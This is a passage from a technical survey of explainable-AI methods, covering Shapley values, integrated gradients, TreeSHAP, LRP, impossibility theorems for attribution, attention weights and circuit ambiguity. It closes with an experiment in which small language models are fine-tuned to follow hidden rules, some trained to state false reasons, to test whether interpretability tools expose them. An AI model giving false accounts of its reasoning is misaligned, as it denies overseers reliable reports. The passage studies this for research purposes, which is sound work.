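DeepLift, for example, explains them differently. It compares each unit's value with its value at the baseline and passes the changes back through the network in proportion. In G, the unit for x₁ rises by 2, the unit for x₂ rises by 1, and the output rises by 2 − 1 = 1, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets −1. In F, the unit for x₁ rises by 3 and the unit for x₂ by 1, so the input of the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1. The output rises by half as much, from 0 to 1, so DeepLift halves the contributions from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

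An applicant who contests a loan decision has good reason to want invariance. Training might produce F or G depending on its random starting point, and the applicant's explanation should not depend on that. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) similarly argues that without invariance, attributions may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure instead of its decisions.

Whether two models count as equivalent under the invariance axiom depends on which output is compared. The two classifiers with logits x₁ and x₁ + 5x₂ agree on every probability but not on their logits. Integrated gradients computed from the logits will therefore give them different attributions without violating the axiom, although anyone who sees only the probabilities cannot tell the models apart.

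Invariance is a defect for other purposes. Suppose one unit in the bank's network predicts the applicant's sex from the other entries on the form, but its outgoing weights are zero. The unit has no effect on current decisions, so an invariant explanation must be the same for this network as for one without the unit. But further training could connect the unit to the output. Engineers who want to know what the network has learned, or what it might do after an update, need an explanation that distinguishes the two networks.

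### Too many inputs to try

Imagine a model that takes the answers to twenty yes/no questions and returns 0 for every combination except one, for which it returns 1. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. An auditor who tries 10,000 at random will miss the exception with probability

(1 − 1/2²⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

Any importance score computed from those 10,000 outputs would then be zero for all twenty questions. The auditor would need to try half of all the combinations to have an even chance of finding the exception. Trying all of them at a hundred queries a second would take about three hours with twenty questions and about 350 years with forty.

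An auditor can also choose queries deliberately, and a well-chosen query can distinguish models that no amount of ordinary data can. If two columns in the bank's records always hold the same number, the models f = x₁ + x₂ and f = 2x₁ agree on every applicant. But if the auditor enters x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the first model returns 0 and the second returns 2. As with shuffled data, the output may be an accident of training, but it still shows that the models differ. To choose such a query, the auditor has to suspect the difference first.

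Auditors can also ask a provider for explanations along with the decisions, but the provider could make the explanations up. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) analyses whether an auditor or a group of users could detect this by pooling the decisions and explanations they have received and checking them for consistency. The number of queries needed can be impractically large, especially with many features. It depends heavily on how local the explanations are, because if each one applies only to a tiny region, two users will rarely hold explanations that could contradict each other.

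*XAudit* (2022) reports more encouraging results for honest explanations. Its worst-case query counts are also high, but in its experiments every type of explanation considerably reduced the average number of queries needed for an audit. It leaves approximate or incorrect explanations to future work, so its results do not address Bhattacharjee's worry about a dishonest provider.

### One score per feature

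Even an auditor with plenty of outputs has to report them in a form people can read. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) derives how complex an explanation must be to keep its error within a limit ε. The complexity of an explanation of the whole model grows exponentially with the number of features. For an explanation near one input, with the number of features fixed, complexity grows only with the logarithm of L/ε, where L is the maximum rate at which the output can change. This is a reason to explain one prediction at a time, but the popular methods go further and reduce the explanation to one number per feature.

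Two properties are supposed to make those numbers trustworthy. A method is complete if its scores add up in the way that Shapley values do:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where X is drawn from the baseline. It is linear, in the sense that matters here, if it treats separate terms separately: when f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), the score of feature j is the score that fⱼ would get by itself. Shapley values with independent replacement have both properties, and so does integrated gradients if the model is smooth enough.

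Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that scores with these two properties can be useless for finding out how a model responds near the input. The bank can illustrate why. An applicant has a credit-card limit of £5,000, and the baseline is a customer with a limit of £8,000. Consider two models in which the limit adds its own separate term to the score:

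| | Between £4,000 and £6,000 | Above £6,000 | Score at £5,000 minus score at £8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | rises 2 points per £1,000 | falls 6 points per £1,000 | 10 |
| Model B | falls 2 points per £1,000 | falls 4 points per £1,000 | 10 |

By linearity, the attribution to the limit depends only on this term, and by completeness it must equal the difference between the term's values at £5,000 and £8,000. Every complete and linear method therefore attributes +10 to the limit in both models. Yet a limit of £6,000 would raise the applicant's score by 2 in model A and lower it by 2 in model B.

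The proof generalises this construction. Given any behaviour near the input and any attribution, it keeps that behaviour and bends the function outside the neighbourhood until the function's average over the baseline produces that attribution. This requires a baseline with some weight outside the neighbourhood and a class of models rich enough to contain the bent function. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough, since the bends can be made of straight segments.

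Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. A user looks at the attribution and decides whether the model behaves in one way near the input (say, rising) or in another (falling). Specificity is the probability that the user correctly accepts "rising", for whichever rising model is hardest to recognise. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability of correctly concluding "falling". The theorem is

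specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

To see why, suppose a rising model and a falling model have the same attribution, and let h be the probability that a user who sees it concludes "falling". Specificity is at most 1 − h and sensitivity is at most h, so their sum cannot exceed 1. A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin also reaches a sum of 1.

The same argument applies to whether the model responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that the criteria had no effect on patients' survival. For a rich class of models, that inference is not guaranteed to hold. The gradient does better if the change in the feature is small enough, because it depends only on the function near the input. Shapley values and integrated gradients can fail however small the change is, because they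 also depend on outputs at the baseline.

### Does it happen to ordinary models?

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average over simple one-feature models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a comes from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the slope is na − 1. If the baseline has a mean of 0 and m is the average of Xⁿ over it, the attribution is a(1 − m) − 1. For example, with a = 1, n = 2 and m = 0.75, the slope is +1 but the attribution is −0.75.

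The signs disagree whenever a lies between 1/n and 1/(1 − m). For m between ½ and 1, Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that this happens 25% to 50% of the time, though their proof gives a minimum of about 28.6%. The proof relies on the baseline having a mean of 0, a condition they omit from their statement of the result. With n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.8, the signs would disagree only about 2% of the time. So the choice of baseline can matter more than the simplicity of the model.

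Their experiments used eight standard datasets, made up of five tables (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three image sets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random starts and computed attributions for 20 test cases per network. They then moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range to find the true answers to two questions. The first was whether the output rose more when the feature went up than when it went down. The second was whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of a comparison set.

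Shapley values and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, did much better on some of the tables. On the images, every method was comparable to guessing.

The results on tables are stronger evidence than the results on images. On tables, some methods found the answer for the same networks and inputs on which Shapley values and integrated gradients failed, so the problem was the scores, not a lack of information. The image results do not show whether the scores were at fault, because each feature was a single pixel and the gradient failed too.

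The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which all these methods recover the model's response exactly. It also doesn't show that Shapley values are wrong. In the bank example, +10 correctly describes how the applicant's limit compares with a limit of £8,000. The mistake is to use a feature's share of a prediction to infer how the prediction would respond if that feature changed.

### Asking the model directly

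As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model until the answer is clear, which requires no access to the model's internals. The applicant who wonders about a limit of £6,000 needs just one more query, with that limit on the form.

Broader questions take more queries. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark, meaning that some combination of changes of up to 5% in those pixels raises the output by 1% or more. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output never changes by more than the largest change in any pixel, roughly 20,000 random queries would detect such a reaction with about 90% probability and no false alarms.

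That figure is too low for the worst case, because it holds only if the combinations the model reacts to lie away from the edges of the tested range. If they lie in a corner, the region that the queries must hit is half as wide for each of the ten pixels, and the auditor needs about a thousand times as many random queries. It is better here to choose the queries deliberately. Testing every combination of three evenly spaced values per pixel takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries and would catch every such reaction.

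For twenty pixels, the same grid has about 3.5 billion points. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no query-based strategy can avoid this kind of growth. By their bound, even the best strategy would need over 900,000 queries for twenty pixels to match the performance they claim for ten. The remedy therefore works well for narrow questions, but broad ones need more queries than the query limit allows.

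### Later impossibility results

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation of one prediction reveals about the rest of the model. They start with the set of functions the model might be, given what the user already knows. The prediction rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining set is less complex than before. They measure complexity by Rademacher complexity, which is high if the set usually contains a function that fits well when random inputs are given random labels.

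The gradient is informative if the user knows that the model is linear, because one prediction and its gradient then determine the whole function, but it is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable. In that case, we can change any function that fits the random labels well in a tiny region around the explained input, so that it has the required gradient there. The region can be small enough to miss all the labelled inputs, so the fit is as good as before. The gradient is also uninformative if the user knows only that the function stays close to a straight line, because it may still have tiny, steep wiggles.

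Shapley values are also uninformative for decision trees in general, but become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are small. Alternatively, the provider can guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood, not just at one point. Günther and colleagues argue that without such assurances, explanations of single predictions are "meaningless", and doubt that these explanations would satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act.

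That conclusion is stronger than the mathematics supports, because the definition counts only what a user learns about the set of possible functions as a whole. A refused applicant who learns that a slightly higher income would raise their score has learned something useful, even if it reveals nothing about other applicants. But the gradient doesn't show how far the score would keep rising, and the applicant may need a large increase.

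*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, shows that when features are correlated, no ranking can simultaneously be faithful to each model, stable across retrained models and complete (ranking every feature). If two equally good models rely on two features in opposite orders, a faithful ranking must change with the model, so it cannot be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to declare the two features tied.

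The theorem follows almost directly from the assumption that good models disagree in this way, so its practical importance depends on how often they do. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and recommend averaging Shapley values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The ranking for a single model can still be correct. A lender may correctly name income as the main reason its current model refused an applicant, but after retraining on the same data, it may have to name the applicant's debt-to-income ratio instead.

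## What does knowing the model's family add?

An auditor who knows that the bank's score is a linear function of income, missed payments and card limit can recover the whole model with four queries. A form with zeros everywhere returns 500. Changing one entry at a time from zero, the auditor gets 503 for £1,000 of income, 460 for one missed payment and 502 for a £1,000 limit. These four scores determine the constant and all three coefficients, so the auditor can work out anybody's score. If the model might be a neural network, the same queries don't determine the score for any other form.

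Knowing the model's family rules out almost every function that fits the model's answers to queries, which helps even an auditor who never sees the model's internals. Seeing the internals mostly adds speed. For some families, an algorithm can use the model's structure to compute in a fraction of a second what would otherwise take more queries than anyone could run. The internals also include quantities that no query returns, such as the splits in a tree or the attention weights in a language model, which people have often misread as measures of importance.

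### Linear models and reasons for refusing credit

For a linear model, the Shapley value (a feature's average contribution over all orders of adding the features) reduces to one subtraction and one multiplication. Let mₖ be the average of feature k in the baseline data. If only the features in S have their actual values, and the others take values drawn from the data without regard to those in S, the average output is

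v(S) = b + Σ wₖxₖ (for k in S) + Σ wₖmₖ (for k not in S).

Adding feature j to S replaces wⱼmⱼ with wⱼxⱼ and leaves every other term alone. The output changes by the same amount whichever features are already in S, so the average over all orders is that amount:

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ).

The formula holds only for independent replacement, because adding income to S under realistic replacement would also change the expected card limit. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) describes LinearSHAP, the usual software version of this formula, as assuming independent features.

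American credit regulation contains nearly the same calculation. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must disclose the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, describes two acceptable ways to choose those reasons from a scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. In a linear model, the score for a factor is wⱼxⱼ and its average is wⱼmⱼ, so both methods pick the features with the most negative Shapley values, using different baselines.

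Take the applicant who scored 556, and suppose the pass mark is 575. The averages below are invented.

| | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Shapley value | Average of those who just passed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £35,000 | −15 | £35,000 | −15 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −20 | 0.9 | −4 |
| Card limit | £3,000 | £8,000 | −10 | £4,000 | −2 |
| Total score | 556 | 601 | −45 | 577 | −21 |

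The missed payment is the main reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but income is the main reason when the comparison is with those who narrowly passed, because most of them have missed a payment too. Either answer is acceptable under the commentary. The second is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to know what separates them from acceptance.

Neither method transfers directly to a model with interactions, because a factor in such a model has no score of its own. Shapley values are an obvious extension, but the choice of replacement then matters legally. The commentary requires the reasons to relate only to factors the system actually scored, and a lender using realistic replacement might name a factor that the model ignores.

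### Trees

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, the best-known shortcut for trees. One of its example trees predicts a patient's risk of disease. The tree splits on fever and then on cough, and returns 80 if the patient has both and 0 otherwise. Each of the four combinations of fever and cough makes up a quarter of the training cases.

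To compute v(S) for a patient with both symptoms, we walk down the tree. If S contains the feature tested at a node, we follow the patient's branch. Otherwise, we follow both branches and weight each by the share of training cases that went that way. With neither symptom known, a quarter of the weight reaches the leaf worth 80, so the output is 20. The output is 40 with only one symptom known and 80 with both. The Shapley values are 30 each for fever and cough.

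Repeating this walk for every subset takes 2ᵖ walks for p features. TreeSHAP goes down the tree once, tracking all the subsets together. At each branch, it records the proportion of subsets that would reach it, with a separate entry for each subset size because the Shapley formula weights subsets by size. At each leaf, it removes one feature at a time from this record to compute how much that feature changed the weight reaching the leaf. The record only has to cover the features tested on the path, because other features cannot affect whether a patient reaches the leaf.

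For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, and a model with p features, the work grows as TLD², compared with TL2ᵖ for the separate walks. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, took 0.08 seconds. Each of these trees has up to 1,024 leaves, so TLD² is about 100 million and TL2ᵖ is about 10³⁶.

At that speed, one can explain every case a model handles. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a test on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. The researchers trained it on one year of records, ran it on the next three, and deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The model's overall error showed no sign of the swap. But when they used the same algorithm to divide the error among the features, the contribution of the feature for one of those rooms changed sharply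 at the time of the swap. The same method also exposed a real fault in the hospital's records that nobody had noticed.

TreeSHAP's results are exact only for its own way of filling in missing features. Lundberg and colleagues present v(S) as the average output among patients who share the known symptoms, but the walk does not compute that average when symptoms are correlated. Suppose 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, and 10% have each symptom alone. Of those with a cough, 80% have a fever. But if the tree splits on fever first and only the cough is known, the walk gives the fever and no-fever branches equal weight.

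For a patient with both symptoms, TreeSHAP then gives 36 to fever and 12 to cough. A tree that splits on cough first computes the same function, but for that tree TreeSHAP gives 12 to fever and 36 to cough. The explanation changes even though every prediction stays the same, whereas the lender's explanation in the last section changed when the lender retrained its model.

Another version of TreeSHAP avoids this by taking the missing values from a background dataset, which gives 24 to each symptom for both trees. This version used to take much more computation. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that a later algorithm reduced the work for n customers and m background cases from a multiple of m × n to a multiple of m + n. Software often offers both versions, so anyone who reports TreeSHAP values should name the one they used.

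People also run TreeSHAP on tree surrogates of other models, as *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes, but the results are then exact only for the surrogate.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Neural networks are built from simple steps whose slopes are known. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes together from the output back to the input, which gives the output's gradient with respect to every feature in a single backward pass instead of many queries to the model.

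A gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose that a network adds 2 points for every £1,000 of card limit up to £20,000 and nothing after that. For an applicant with a limit of £30,000, the gradient is zero, although the limit has added 40 points. Integrated gradients handles this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

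With a baseline limit of zero, the slope is 2 for two thirds of the line and 0 for the rest. The average slope is 4/3, and multiplying it by 30 gives the missing 40 points.

For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), both features equal α on the line between the two points. The slope for x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 2α², which averages 2/3, and the slope for x₂ is x₁² = α², which averages 1/3. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the two outputs. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of points, and comparing the scores' total with that difference shows whether there were enough. Using only α = 1/4 and α = 3/4 gives 0.625 and 0.3125, which add up to about 0.94 instead of 1.

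The Shapley values for the same function and baseline are ½ and ½, because neither feature changes the output without the other. Integrated gradients gives x₁ twice as much as x₂ because it raises both features together, and the output is then twice as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Both methods are complete, and the model doesn't determine which split is right.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, until it reaches the input. In the simplest rule, unit i receives

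Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where aᵢ is its activation and wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j. Each unit passes back its relevance in proportion to what it received from each source.

Consider a network with two hidden units:

f = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

At (1, 1), the hidden units contribute 3 and 2, so the output is 5. The first unit received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, a total of 1, so its relevance of 3 becomes 6 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. The second unit received 1 from each input, so its relevance of 2 becomes 1 for each. The final scores are 7 and −2, which again add up to 5.

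This rule divides by the sum of the contributions to a unit, so it can produce huge scores of opposite sign when those contributions nearly cancel. Practitioners therefore use variants, including one that counts only positive contributions. For this network, that variant gives 4 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The score for x₂ has changed sign, although raising x₂ slightly still lowers the output. Interpreting an LRP heatmap therefore requires knowing which rule produced it.

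Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients averages dozens or hundreds of gradients. Researchers have extended LRP to transformers, the networks behind current language models. One adaptation, relevance patching, uses LRP to locate the internal components that drive an output.

### A hidden network in nearest-neighbour classifiers

Gradient-based explanations don't work on a k-nearest-neighbours classifier because it decides by a vote, which has no gradient. Bley and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting the classifier as a neural network that makes the same decisions.

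Suppose k = 3, so that two votes decide the class. The positive class wins exactly when the second-nearest positive case is closer than the second-nearest negative case. If the positive cases are at distances 1 and 2 from the new case and the negative ones are at 1.5 and 3, the three nearest are positive, negative and positive, and the vote is 2 to 1. The network outputs the squared distance to the second-nearest negative case minus the squared distance to the second-nearest positive case, which is 3² − 2² = 5. This number is positive whenever the positive class wins, but it shrinks gradually as the new case approaches the boundary.

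The network's first layer has one linear unit for every pair of a positive case uᵢ and a negative case uⱼ. It computes

zᵢⱼ = 2(uᵢ − uⱼ) · (x − (uᵢ + uⱼ)/2),

which equals the squared distance from x to uⱼ minus the squared distance from x to uᵢ. The next two layers select the appropriate pair by ranking. Bley and colleagues then run LRP backwards through these layers, spreading the relevance over several neighbours near the deciding ones. They give a similar construction for support vector machines, which classify a case by its weighted similarity to selected training cases.

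The explanation takes as much computation as two evaluations of the original classifier, because the sum over pairs separates into two ordinary sums. To test accuracy, Bley and colleagues removed features in order of their scores and recorded how soon the classification flipped. They report that their method outperformed common model-agnostic ones on a broad range of datasets, which is good evidence that the scores identify features that matter to the decision. But the rewritten network outputs a distance gap instead of a vote count, and many other functions have the same decision boundary, so the scores explain the particular function that Bley and colleagues chose. The scores also depend on a setting for the reference point, for which intermediate values worked best.

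### When exact Shapley values are too expensive

Every family above has a fast method, but only linear models and trees have fast exact Shapley values. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) explained this difference for independent features by proving that computing a model's Shapley values is as hard as computing its average output. The Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average output, so anyone who has them can work out the average. Conversely, Van den Broeck and colleagues showed how to recover the Shapley values from a modest number of such averages, each computed with altered probabilities for the features.

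The average output of a linear model is its output at the average input. The average is harder to compute for logistic regression, which passes a linear sum z through the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to get a probability. If the weights are very large, the probability is close to 1 when the sum is positive and close to 0 when it is negative, so averaging over all combinations of yes/no features amounts to counting the combinations with a positive sum. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing this average is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

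The same logistic regression becomes easy if one explains a different output. Its log-odds are the linear sum itself, so the formula wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ) applies. Its odds, the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default, are a product with one factor per feature. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, use this to compute exact Shapley values. If feature j multiplies the odds by uⱼ compared with a baseline whose odds are 1, then

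φⱼ = (uⱼ − 1) ∫₀¹ Πₖ≠ⱼ (1 − t + t·uₖ) dt.

The method includes each feature other than the one being explained with probability t. Feature k then multiplies the odds by 1 − t + t·uₖ on average, and because the inclusions are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. Averaging over t gives each set of included features its Shapley weight. This average is the integral of a polynomial in t, so a weighted sum of the polynomial's values at about p/2 points gives it exactly.

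If two features multiply the odds by 8 and 2, their Shapley values are 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 and 1 × 4.5 = 4.5, a 70% to 30% split. On the log-odds scale, the split is 75% to 25%. Mohammadi and colleagues applied the method to a medical survival model with 396,065 features. An exact explanation took about five minutes on a graphics processor, or 0.36 seconds when they allowed an error of up to one millionth.

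Marzouk and colleagues extended the analysis to more model families and more ways of replacing features. The table covers independent replacement and combines their results with the earlier ones.

| Model and output | Fast exact method? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes | Each feature contributes separately |
| Sum or average of trees | Yes | Each leaf depends only on the features on its path |
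| Logistic regression, log-odds | Yes | The output is linear |
| Logistic regression, odds | Yes | The output is a product of single-feature factors |
| Logistic regression, probability | No | The average output amounts to a counting problem |
| Forest that reports the majority vote | No | The vote depends on the trees jointly |
| Neural network in general | No | A single sigmoid unit is already a logistic regression |

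Exact values are harder to compute when the replacements are realistic. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that if the replacements come from the rows of a dataset that match the known features, the problem is #P-hard for all these families. It stays hard even for a model that just returns one of its inputs, because the difficulty comes from the dependence between the features. TreeSHAP therefore cannot be changed to compute these values exactly at its present speed unless a large class of problems is much easier than computer scientists believe.

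Later work looks for exceptions among neural networks. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, study binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1. For any fixed width (number of units per layer), computing exact Shapley values takes polynomial time, but fixing the number of layers does not help. This exception is small, since networks for images and language commonly have layers hundreds or thousands of units wide. *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead seeks provable bounds on a network's exact Shapley values.

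These results concern exact values in the worst case, so they do not rule out brute force for models with few features or sampling for larger ones. But claims of fast exact values for neural networks deserve suspicion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that DeepSHAP, an extension of DeepLift, is exact for networks made of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline. Network G from the last section is a counterexample, because DeepLift gives its features 2 and −1, while their Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5.

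### Importance scores inside a forest

Tree software usually reports an importance score that needs no queries. Each split of the training cases reduces the error (or "impurity") within the resulting groups, and a feature's score is the total reduction from the splits that use it. People call this score gain, impurity importance or Gini importance.

Fever and cough are interchangeable in the tree that returns 80 for patients with both symptoms. But the first split, on fever, reduces the mean squared error from 1,200 to 800, and the second, on cough, reduces it from 800 to 0. Cough gets an importance score of 800 and fever gets 400 only because the tree splits on cough second.

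Lundberg and colleagues then change the tree so that a cough adds 10 to the risk by itself. This makes cough the more important feature, so training now splits on it first. But cough's gain falls to 625, while fever's rises to 800. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley value for cough correctly rises from 30 to 35, and fever's stays at 30. Gain fails here because it depends on the order in which training reduced the error, and a feature can become more influential yet move to a position in the tree where splitting on it reduces the error less.

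Gain also favours features with many different values. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in Random Forest Variable Importance Measures*, simulated outcomes unrelated to any of the features. Impurity importance should have been about equal for all the features, but it was higher for those with more categories.

The cause is the number of ways each feature can split the cases. A yes/no feature has only one. A number that differs for each of 120 patients has 119 possible cut-off points, and a feature with 20 unordered categories can form two groups in 524,287 ways. If each of the 119 cut-offs had an independent 1% chance of looking useful by luck, the chance that at least one did would be 70%. The true figure is lower because neighbouring cut-offs are not independent, but the tree still picks the cut-off that looks most useful. Gain then includes any luck in the feature's importance,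 because it measures the error on the same cases that the tree used to choose the split.

In a bank's lending model, this bias could make an applicant's postcode look more important than whether they have ever defaulted. Strobl and colleagues recommended growing forests on samples drawn without replacement and using a statistical test to choose the feature for each split. Computing permutation importance on data not used for training is a simpler check, because a split that fitted noise does not improve predictions on that data.

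### Attention weights

A network with attention computes a weight for each word in a text, and the weights add up to 1. It then uses them to take a weighted average of the words' vectors (the lists of numbers that represent them). Because the weights look like percentages of importance, many papers in the 2010s shaded the highly weighted words in a text as an explanation of the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. Jain and Wallace could also find very different weights that produced almost the same prediction. For example, if two words have the same vector v, then 0.9v + 0.1v equals 0.1v + 0.9v, so moving attention from one word to the other doesn't change the prediction.

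Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each prediction while keeping the rest of the network fixed, so a trained model might never produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole adversarial models to make similar predictions with different attention. When they transferred the weights to a simpler model, the original weights were more useful than the adversarial ones. They also found that on some datasets, replacing the weights with equal ones hardly reduced accuracy, so attention could not explain much there.

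The reply showed that trained attention weights carry information, but it did not show that a word's weight measures its effect on the prediction. Later work mostly moved away from using the raw weights that way. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The Elephant in the Interpretability Room*, argued that to find which inputs matter to a prediction, people should use methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients and LRP. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that a word's contribution to the mixture also depends on its vector, so a word with a weight of 0.9 adds little if its vector is close to zero.

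Transformers apply attention in many layers, and after the first layer, the vector at each position already contains information from other words. A high attention weight on the position of "not" in a later layer therefore does not prove that the network is using the word "not".

### Several circuits in one network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to go beyond scores and find the algorithm a network runs. They often aim to identify a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces a behaviour when everything else is switched off, and then describe what each unit in it does.

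Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such explanations are unique. In networks small enough to search exhaustively, trained on simple logical functions, they found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for it in the network, more than one algorithm passed the usual causal tests, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

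A toy case shows how both kinds of ambiguity arise. Suppose two hidden units each compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) for inputs of 0 or 1, and the network outputs "yes" if the units' sum exceeds 0.5. Each unit equals 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Either unit alone is enough to produce every correct answer, so there are two equally small circuits. The other ambiguity arises with a unit that computes x₁ + x₂. It can be described as computing "x₁ or x₂" if it counts as "on" above 0.5, or "x₁ and x₂" if the threshold is 1.5.

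In the equivalent networks of the last section, the ambiguity came from not seeing the weights. Here the researchers can see every weight and run any experiment they like, yet several explanations still meet the criteria for a good one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not be necessary if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. But control can also fail when there are several valid explanations. An engineer who finds only one of the two units in the toy network and switches it off will see no change, because the other unit still produces every answer.

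## Does looking inside help to predict what a language model will do?

A network can have several valid explanations, but any of them is useful if it lets people predict what the network will do on new inputs. Researchers can test this with language models. They give one auditor some of the model's answers, give another the same answers plus a reading from inside the network, and see which auditor better predicts the model's behavior.

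The comparison is easy to get wrong, because a language model can also answer questions about its own behavior. Suppose a tool for looking inside the model reveals that a bank's chatbot turns away everyone under 25. The tool has added little if the chatbot would have given the same information when asked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando* (2026), and designed their experiment to control for it.

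### Hidden rules in 720 small models

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each input describes a case with ten named fields, five numerical and five with two possible values. In one scenario, the case is a car, with fields such as price, horsepower and colour, and the model recommends whether to buy it. The other two involve choosing films and judging whether a request violates a safety policy.

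Each rule is a random decision tree that uses one to four of the ten fields. A two-field rule might accept used cars below $30,000 and new cars below $60,000. The rule never appears in the prompt, because training stores it in the model's weights.

A third of the models learned to give only the answer. Another third learned to add the true reason, such as "no, because the price is above $60,000". The rest learned to give the right answer with a false reason, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one.

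An agent then receives ten random cases with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one tool's output for the same cases. GPT-5.1 uses this material to write a rule in words, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 further cases. The score is the share of the model's answers that the agent predicts correctly.

The simplest tool asks the model for its reasons. It starts the model's reply with the answer and the word "because", and lets the model continue. This is called prefilling, and it needs no internal access. The other tools do:

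- The gradient tool measures how strongly the model's preference for yes over no responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word, and adds up the results for each field.
- Relevance patching does the same with a modified backward pass, based on layer-wise relevance propagation.
- The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network into words, as if they came from the last layer.
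- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" out of thousands, each with a label such as "car brands and models".
- Circuit tracing draws a graph of how such features influence one another between the input and the answer.

In activation patching, researchers replace one internal activation with its value from another input and record how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component they test. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that uses gradients to estimate all those changes at once. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with relevance scores, a method called relevance patching. It reports a closer match than attribution patching to the effects measured by activation patching in several models, including Gemma-2-2B.

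### How much each tool helped

The table gives the percentage of answers predicted correctly, averaged over all rules and scenarios. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way.

| What the agent had | Models with no explanation | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
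| Examples and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
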